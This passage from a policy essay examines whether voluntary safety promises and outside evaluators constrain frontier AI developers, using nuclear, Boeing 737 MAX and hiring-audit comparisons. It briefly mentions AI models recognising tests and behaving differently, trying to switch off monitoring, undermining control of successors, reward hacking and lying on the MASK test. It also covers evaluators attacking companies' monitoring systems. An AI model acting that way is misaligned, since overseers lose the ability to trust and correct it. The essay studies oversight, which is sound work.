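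A regulator's backing may help explain why self-regulation worked better in nuclear power than in the chemical industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect their plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful. The institute could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close a plant. According to King and Lenox, the institute did this twice, and the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Nuclear operators also faced less competition than chemical companies, so the regulator may not explain the whole difference. But King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it.

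In 2002 the chemical industry's association overhauled Responsible Care and adopted certification, the trade magazine Quality Digest reported in 2006. One reason was that the law had caught up with the programme, and only about a quarter of it still went beyond legal requirements. So Responsible Care did not stop lawmakers from regulating the industry, though they might have acted sooner without it.

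### The Boeing 737 MAX

Outside oversight can also fail when the regulator has all the powers it needs. Boeing's 737 MAX passed one of the most demanding safety reviews in any industry. Two of the new planes then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s and handled differently in some steep manoeuvres. The company also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

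The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but American law lets the agency delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries and decided on their promotions. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

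MCAS was fairly weak in its original design and worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's horizontal surface about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know about these changes when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury later acquitted the more senior pilot of fraud.

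Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation of MCAS within four seconds. The House transportation committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

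Before the first crash, the FAA had clear standards and could have refused to certify the aircraft. Oversight failed because important facts known to Boeing employees did not reach the agency.

After the crash in Indonesia, the FAA knew much more and still acted too weakly. It told airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the aircraft pushed its nose down, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA grounded the MAX only in March 2019, three days after the crash in Ethiopia and after most other countries had done so.

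The grounding lasted 20 months and forced Boeing to redesign MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and never overpowers the pilot. The FAA also required simulator training. This is strong evidence that oversight constrained Boeing, because the company had resisted that training for years and lost billions of dollars while the aircraft could not fly.

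In December 2020 Congress also changed the certification process. Manufacturers now have to disclose details of systems like MCAS to the FAA, the agency approves each employee who acts for it, and supervisors who pressure these employees face penalties. But Congress kept delegation, and Boeing still pays the employees. An expert panel set up by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. The employees therefore still depend on the company they check, which is part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat.

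Delegation alone is too simple an explanation for the crashes. Manufacturers had certified much of their own work for decades while flying became far safer, and the FAA could hardly have hired enough specialists to do all of that work itself. FAA engineers might also have missed the danger. The case shows that delegation can hide a fatal flaw, but not how often it does, because Congress did not investigate the aircraft on which Boeing's employees caught a serious flaw in time.

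### How far the comparison with AI goes

The studies of factories and workplaces are convincing because they cover hundreds or thousands of similar sites, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Suppose a regulator inspected three of six developers, chosen at random, and those three turned out to be the safest. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so this would happen by luck one time in 20. No experiment on six companies could give a clearer answer, and none could detect a moderate effect like the one in California.

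A regulator could get around part of this problem by randomly selecting individual safety tests, rather than whole companies, and having a second team repeat them. In Gujarat, the engineers repeated a random selection of individual measurements. Repeating a developer's tests would show whether its reports were accurate, but not whether the re-checks made its models safer.

Repeating an auditor's measurements can expose dishonesty only if there is agreement about how to measure. Two engineers sampling the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two teams testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack may get very different results because one gave the model better tools or more attempts. That difference would not prove that anyone had been dishonest. Factories can also cut their emissions on the day an auditor comes, and similarly, AI models can sometimes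 recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to check each pollutant against. Aviation regulators broadly require that a failure capable of destroying an airliner happen less than once in a billion flying hours. No comparable standard exists for frontier AI.

The timescales also differ. The researchers followed workplaces for up to five years after an inspection and chemical plants for ten years in all. An AI developer may replace a model within months, which leaves little time to find a problem, penalise the company and see whether it improves. The harms that worry people most, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands, may also never have happened, in which case there is no injury rate for oversight to reduce.

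Aircraft certification resembles frontier AI oversight more closely because a few companies make complicated products, disasters are rare, and the regulator depends on the companies' own experts. But the 737 MAX is a single case, chosen because it went wrong, and the strongest evidence that oversight works comes from the industries least like AI.

Some of the differences make AI easier to oversee. OSHA and its state partners cover millions of workplaces and will never inspect most of them in a given year. So few companies develop frontier AI that a regulator could keep permanent staff at every one.

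## Whether developers keep safety promises that no one can enforce

AI developers have made many promises that, like those of Responsible Care, no outsider can enforce. They made some jointly to governments and wrote others into their own safety frameworks. The joint promises are easier to compare because every company signed much the same text.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments on AI to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have experts attack their models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run a model.

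Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored each company separately on every indicator. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

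A company could therefore keep a promise, publish nothing about it and score zero, although only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Other scores are generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child abuse material.

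Wang and colleagues report that companies scored an average of 52 percent for keeping their safety promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

| Part of a commitment | Companies that documented it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
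| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies had good reason to describe what their models can do, since those descriptions are also advertising. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government consortium.

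A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise in some areas than in others. Companies may keep quiet about how they guard their model weights because the details would help a thief, though at least one company met each of the three indicators on the subject. That reason doesn't apply to rewards for outsiders who find flaws, because a reward scheme is useful only if people know about it. Yet eight companies scored zero there too.

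The scores also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, though both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. This would be the screening effect von Stein described for treaties. The researchers did not compare signatories with companies that never signed. They recommend that each signatory publish what it did differently because of a promise.

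The study's evidence ends in December 2024. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have written laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks, so some of what was voluntary is now a legal duty. Outside testing is still uneven. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished some testing only after its own staff were already using the model widely. The index uses different measures from the study, so it can't show whether the 52 percent would be higher today.

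### The election accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. One of its eight commitments was transparency to the public, so a company that reported nothing was breaking a promise. Companies that signed the White House commitments could generally report nothing without breaking one.

In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a policy institute, examined three chances companies had to report their progress. When Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee, wrote to them, 85 percent gave him some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Companies may have answered Warner more often because ignoring a senator seemed riskier than ignoring researchers.

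The companies that responded addressed about two-thirds of the commitments on average. Google described specific spending, including €25 million for a fact-checking fund, while X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation. The Brennan Center could not verify these answers because the accord set no common measures and gave outsiders no right to audit. Even Google's answer doesn't show that the accord caused the spending.

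### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are unusually easy to track because the company publishes old versions and logs the changes. The first version, from September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would need. If the models' capabilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

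The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records changes in both directions.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | What it tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months between full tests instead of three | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
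| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular risk reports, with outside review of some |
| April 2026 | None | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order outside reviews |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see unredacted risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Disclosure of every redaction |

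Anthropic lengthened the gap between tests after a small breach. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and argued that a three-month deadline produced rushed tests. That argument is reasonable, but a company that can change its own deadline will always be able to find a reasonable argument for doing so.

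The February 2026 rewrite mattered far more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped while others carried on. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave further reasons: tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could achieve the strongest security alone. Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it required a major sacrifice, acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which it paused and weaker rivals did not, "has not yet arisen".

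People disagree about whether this was a breach. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted the same day, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word. Anthropic may well have complied with the wording of its policy, but a promise with that exception gives the public little protection when developers face competitive pressure, which is when the public would most need it.

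Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different argument for the change. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. But a strict promise can still undermine the tests it relies on, because the people judging them know that an unwelcome result would stop the business.

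Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk of catastrophe, until its own safeguards are as good. Anthropic has no duty to wait if a careless rival is about to release a similar model, though it says it would strongly consider pausing outside these two situations too. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

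### The same retreat at three rivals

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and the grades it gives companies are matters of opinion, but the companies' safety frameworks are public, so readers can check the finding.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers have released. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm has not risen, and keep its safeguards more protective than those of the other developers. The framework still provides for halting development of a model with "critical" capabilities, so OpenAI has weakened its promise but not abandoned it. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule the internal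 group that advises on safety.

Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and risky use inside the company. But the index's reviewers concluded that the company had effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause, and they could not tell which internal body could overrule executives to stop a release. Meta's April 2026 framework covers loss of control over AI systems and leaves release decisions to its Chief AI Officer or a director of risk. One reviewer judged that Meta had also backslid on pausing. Another thought the exception for competitors' behaviour now applied to all the developers.

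Gallagher recalls that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Companies did drop the promise to pause, but they kept the frameworks and made them more detailed in some respects.

An invented example illustrates why promises to pause are fragile. Suppose two developers can each wait three months to add a safeguard. If both wait, neither gains nor loses. If only one waits, it loses $300 million in business and its rival gains $200 million. If neither waits, accidents and a price war cost each $100 million.

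Suppose two rival developers have each promised to delay a launch. If both wait, each breaks even, and if both launch early, each loses $100 million. If only one launches early, it gains $200 million and the other loses $300 million. Each therefore does $200 million better by launching early, whatever the other does. A promise to wait will hold only if breaking it would cost the developer more than $200 million in expected fines or lost reputation, or if the developer cares about more than money.

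In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would also support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these offers depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify.

### When developers did hold back

The best evidence that a voluntary framework led a developer to add a safeguard comes from Anthropic's protections against biological and chemical weapons. In October 2024 Anthropic published plans for filters that would screen users' requests and its models' answers. It switched on these stricter protections in May 2025. Anthropic says the framework made it develop better filters, and that it added safeguards as a precaution where tests were ambiguous.

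The order of events supports that account, because the requirement came before the plan and the plan before the filters. Anthropic might have built something similar anyway, since a company whose model helped someone make a biological weapon would itself face a catastrophe. Some other developers have also adopted such filters, though they may have been copying Anthropic or responding to the same danger. The policy probably affected when the filters arrived and how good they were. There is weaker evidence that Anthropic sacrificed much to keep its promise, because it called the cost reasonable and, in the same month, narrowed the security half of the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

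In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic did not make it generally available. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, so the decision is not clear evidence that a safety promise constrained it. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for complying with the law, does cover cyberattacks and may have played a part. The company may also have feared liability or simply thought the release would be wrong.

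Anthropic has also met some of the softer goals that replaced its firmer commitments. In February 2026, it promised to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. The goal required real work, but Anthropic chose it and judged the result, and a better way to find holes in its product would be useful to the company even without the promise.

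Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of a developer keeping its limits even when it loses business. The company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. However, between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier, broader bans on military work and sought defence partnerships.

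### Which promises last

Developers are most likely to keep promises that also help their business. Every company that signed the White House commitments reported its models' capabilities, and the eight whose models generate images or audio averaged 84 percent on labelling AI-generated content. Many of those eight already belonged to the industry body that sets standards for such labels.

Developers may not keep a promise even when doing so takes little effort. Answering a questionnaire about elections is easy, but most companies didn't answer the Brennan Center's. Mistral, a French developer, signed a 2024 pledge in Seoul to set out how it would manage severe risks, but by June 2026 it had not published a safety framework.

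Publishing a safety promise makes it easier to catch a developer breaking it, but doesn't necessarily prevent the breach. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set an unusually clear limit in its safety framework, saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that xAI considered the limit irrelevant to a coding model. Outsiders could spot the problem because the limit was a specific number, but no law yet required xAI to follow its framework, and the model stayed on sale.

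A safety promise should be easier to keep when rivals make it too, because no developer then falls behind by keeping it. Rivals' participation did help safety frameworks spread, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting theirs within months of Anthropic's. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised to pause, and all four retreated from those promises. Agreement among rivals apparently isn't enough when each suspects the others will break their promises and nobody can punish them for it.

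Making a promise enforceable can also change what a company is willing to promise. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the framework much thinner than the policy and says it contains no binding safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's summary is more favorable, describing levels of capability that each require a safety argument. By either account, Anthropic kept its more detailed promises out of the document that the state can enforce.

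### What would show that a promise binds

To judge whether a promise constrains a developer, outsiders need a case in which the developer kept it against its own interests. They also need to know when the developer chose to break it. Companies tend to announce their own restraint, but they have little reason to announce that managers overruled the safety staff.

A public log could fill this gap if it covered every major model, including those that caused no controversy. For each model, the company would record the kind of evidence an investigator would want in the hypothetical Larkfield case, such as the original launch date, any change to the limit, the safety staff's advice, and whether managers followed it.

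The most persuasive evidence that developers keep such promises would be a case in which a model failed a safety test and its developer held it back for months while a competitor sold something similar, then left the limit unchanged. The Pentagon dispute comes closest, though it concerned a customer's demands, not a failed test. Anthropic has promised to commission a yearly outside review of whether it follows its policy, but the reviewers will examine procedure, not outcomes.

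Developers' safety promises may soon face a harder test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. That threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and the company based its decision on the models it expects to build. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

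Under the original policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model crossed such a threshold without adequate safeguards. The version it still listed as current on 2 December requires more security work, closer monitoring and outside review, but it requires a delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors applies. If Anthropic holds back a model while its rivals release theirs, that would be a clearer case of voluntary restraint than the filters of 2025. It would be hard to attribute that restraint to the promise, though, because the policy no longer requires it.

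## What outside evaluators and mandatory audits can change

An outside team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work before Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Such arrangements spread quickly in 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI invited people from other organisations to work in their offices and publish their findings, though no law required it. New York City has enforced a law since 2023 that requires audits of some hiring software, and the law's record shows how compulsory audits can go wrong.

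### What an evaluator needs

Outsiders used to test most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against the people in charge of them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model could do damage inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning the model. And a model may behave well because it recognises the test. According to Apollo, the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face arose long before the model was finished, and testing the finished model could not have caught it.

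The amount of access matters as well as the timing. Suppose a company holds 1,000 records of a model's work, and in ten of them the model tried to switch off its monitoring. An evaluator who reads 50 records chosen at random has about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten, while one who reads 500 has about a 0.1 percent chance. If the company picks the records, nobody can calculate the chance, and finding no attempts is very weak evidence that there were none.

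An evaluator has to be free to say publicly what it found and what it could not examine. It also needs an income that doesn't depend on its verdict, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed. Anthropic accepts much of this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants evaluators who have expertise in how tests of AI models go wrong, own no equity in the developer and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

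Somebody must also have the authority to act on the findings, whether a regulator, a court or the developer's own board.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on 12 September to do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November.

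| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models | Staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
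| Power to stop a release | None | None |

METR's team works at Anthropic on Anthropic's equipment and can use internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports. Anthropic also uses two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's agreements are more like separate research projects. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo wants to know whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

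Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The review examines how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure it is trained on. Even a review this short can be valuable, because OpenAI relies on the tests for every model. But it covers only the tests, so Transluce could find them excellent without learning whether managers act on the results.

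The fourth organisation, Goodfire, is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the pledge but welcomed it because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz found this explanation plausible but also saw it as a sign that the company was retreating from Altman's stronger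 commitment.

By early December Apollo, too, had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might not be able to tell whether the models could act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo had made the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. This right doesn't give Apollo more access, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to present an inconclusive study as one that found no problems.

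### Whether METR is independent

METR has the deepest access of any evaluator, so critics have examined its independence most closely. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

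METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes this is unproven.

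The charge of financial dependence is weaker than the others. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably survive without Anthropic's free computing, but it would find it harder to survive without access. Anthropic chose METR, and no law stops Anthropic from dropping it if it becomes a nuisance. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they work for the government.

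METR's published work suggests that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that its evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

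METR still ended up agreeing with Anthropic about the risk. It did so again in November, when it reviewed the company's August report and found that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. Both conclusions may well be right, but neither case tests what would happen if METR concluded that a model Anthropic wanted to release was too dangerous.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

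The November review was part of a larger study. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

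METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

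METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, when the overall pace doubled, AI alone raised it by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If the overall factor was 1.3, AI's factor would be 1.24, and if it was 3, AI's would be 2.6. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the pace by AI, so the evidence suggested that the company was close to the threshold but didn't show whether it had crossed it.

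METR objected to the August report because of this uncertainty. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, the central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

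The public would not have learned this from Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic's sentence was defensible, but it left out that the company was close to the threshold and unsure of the number.

### What Anthropic removed

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

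METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive.

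The redactions were far more serious than in some of METR's earlier work. OpenAI also reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication, but Lucas Sato of METR said at the time that the removals did not change METR's conclusions or tone.

Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed only what the explanation covers, and no second team or regulator could read the full version and judge. The explanation is reasonable because competitors could copy the method if a report described exactly how AI had doubled a company's pace, which would speed up the race that worries Anthropic's critics. Outside evaluators can also be targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

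The assessment is an imperfect test of the terms Anthropic announced in October. Most of the work took place before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just make narrow redactions. If Anthropic redacts as much evidence from the embedded team's future reports, the new terms will have made little difference to the public.

### What changed and what was only disclosed

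On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it had met the threshold. The declaration triggered further duties under the company's policy, but not a pause.

The timing suggests that METR influenced the decision, but there are other explanations. Anthropic's own estimate in August was already close to two. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose a development this important to investors. Before crediting METR with the decision, one would want to see an internal draft from October in which Anthropic still planned to say it was below the threshold.

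| METR's work in 2026 | What it brought to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Evidence too weak for the conclusion | METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text; the conclusion stood |
| Three-week attacks on internal monitoring at Anthropic (March) and OpenAI (October) | New vulnerabilities in both companies' systems | Each company could repair flaws it had not known about |
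| Assessment of AI research and review of the August report | A pace about twice as fast; a public report that understated it | Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold |

The attacks on monitoring are the kind of work most likely to change a developer's conduct. In each, one or two outsiders tried to get past the system that watches for misbehaving AI agents. The results were specific, the company could confirm them by repeating the attack, and fixing the flaws served its own interests. A finding that progress is dangerously fast has none of these advantages, and the obvious remedy is expensive.

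The February episode was mainly a correction to a document. Better documents help outsiders, but neither the risk rating nor the model changed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether the company was right to withhold it.

Even an evaluator with full access and the power to publish everything would need a standard to measure a developer against. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If Cotra is right, redactions do more damage in AI than in accounting, because other researchers need the evidence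 to work out the standards.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's audits have a much clearer standard. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

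The auditor mainly calculates the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Suppose a tool recommends 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, unless doing so breaks another anti-discrimination law.

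In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audits from only 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 percent).

The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. Many may not have used such software. Others may have used it and decided that the law did not apply, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so an employer is covered only if it relies on the score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule a human conclusion. If a recruiter weighs the score equally with an interview, the employer can conclude that it needs no audit.

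Only the employer knows how its recruiters use the score, and the law doesn't make it explain to anyone how it decided whether the audit requirement applies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." Green found the same weakness in rules about decisions made "solely" by a machine.

This discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, which may be because the tools are fair. But an employer whose audit came out at 0.75 has a strong reason to decide that its tool falls outside the definition because its recruiters have the final say, and to publish nothing. If enough employers do this, the public record will look reassuring however biased the tools in use are.

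For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of the new audits. They found that there was wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor and that auditors struggled to get the data they needed. They also concluded that industry lobbying had helped to narrow the definition of the tools covered.

### Waiting for complaints

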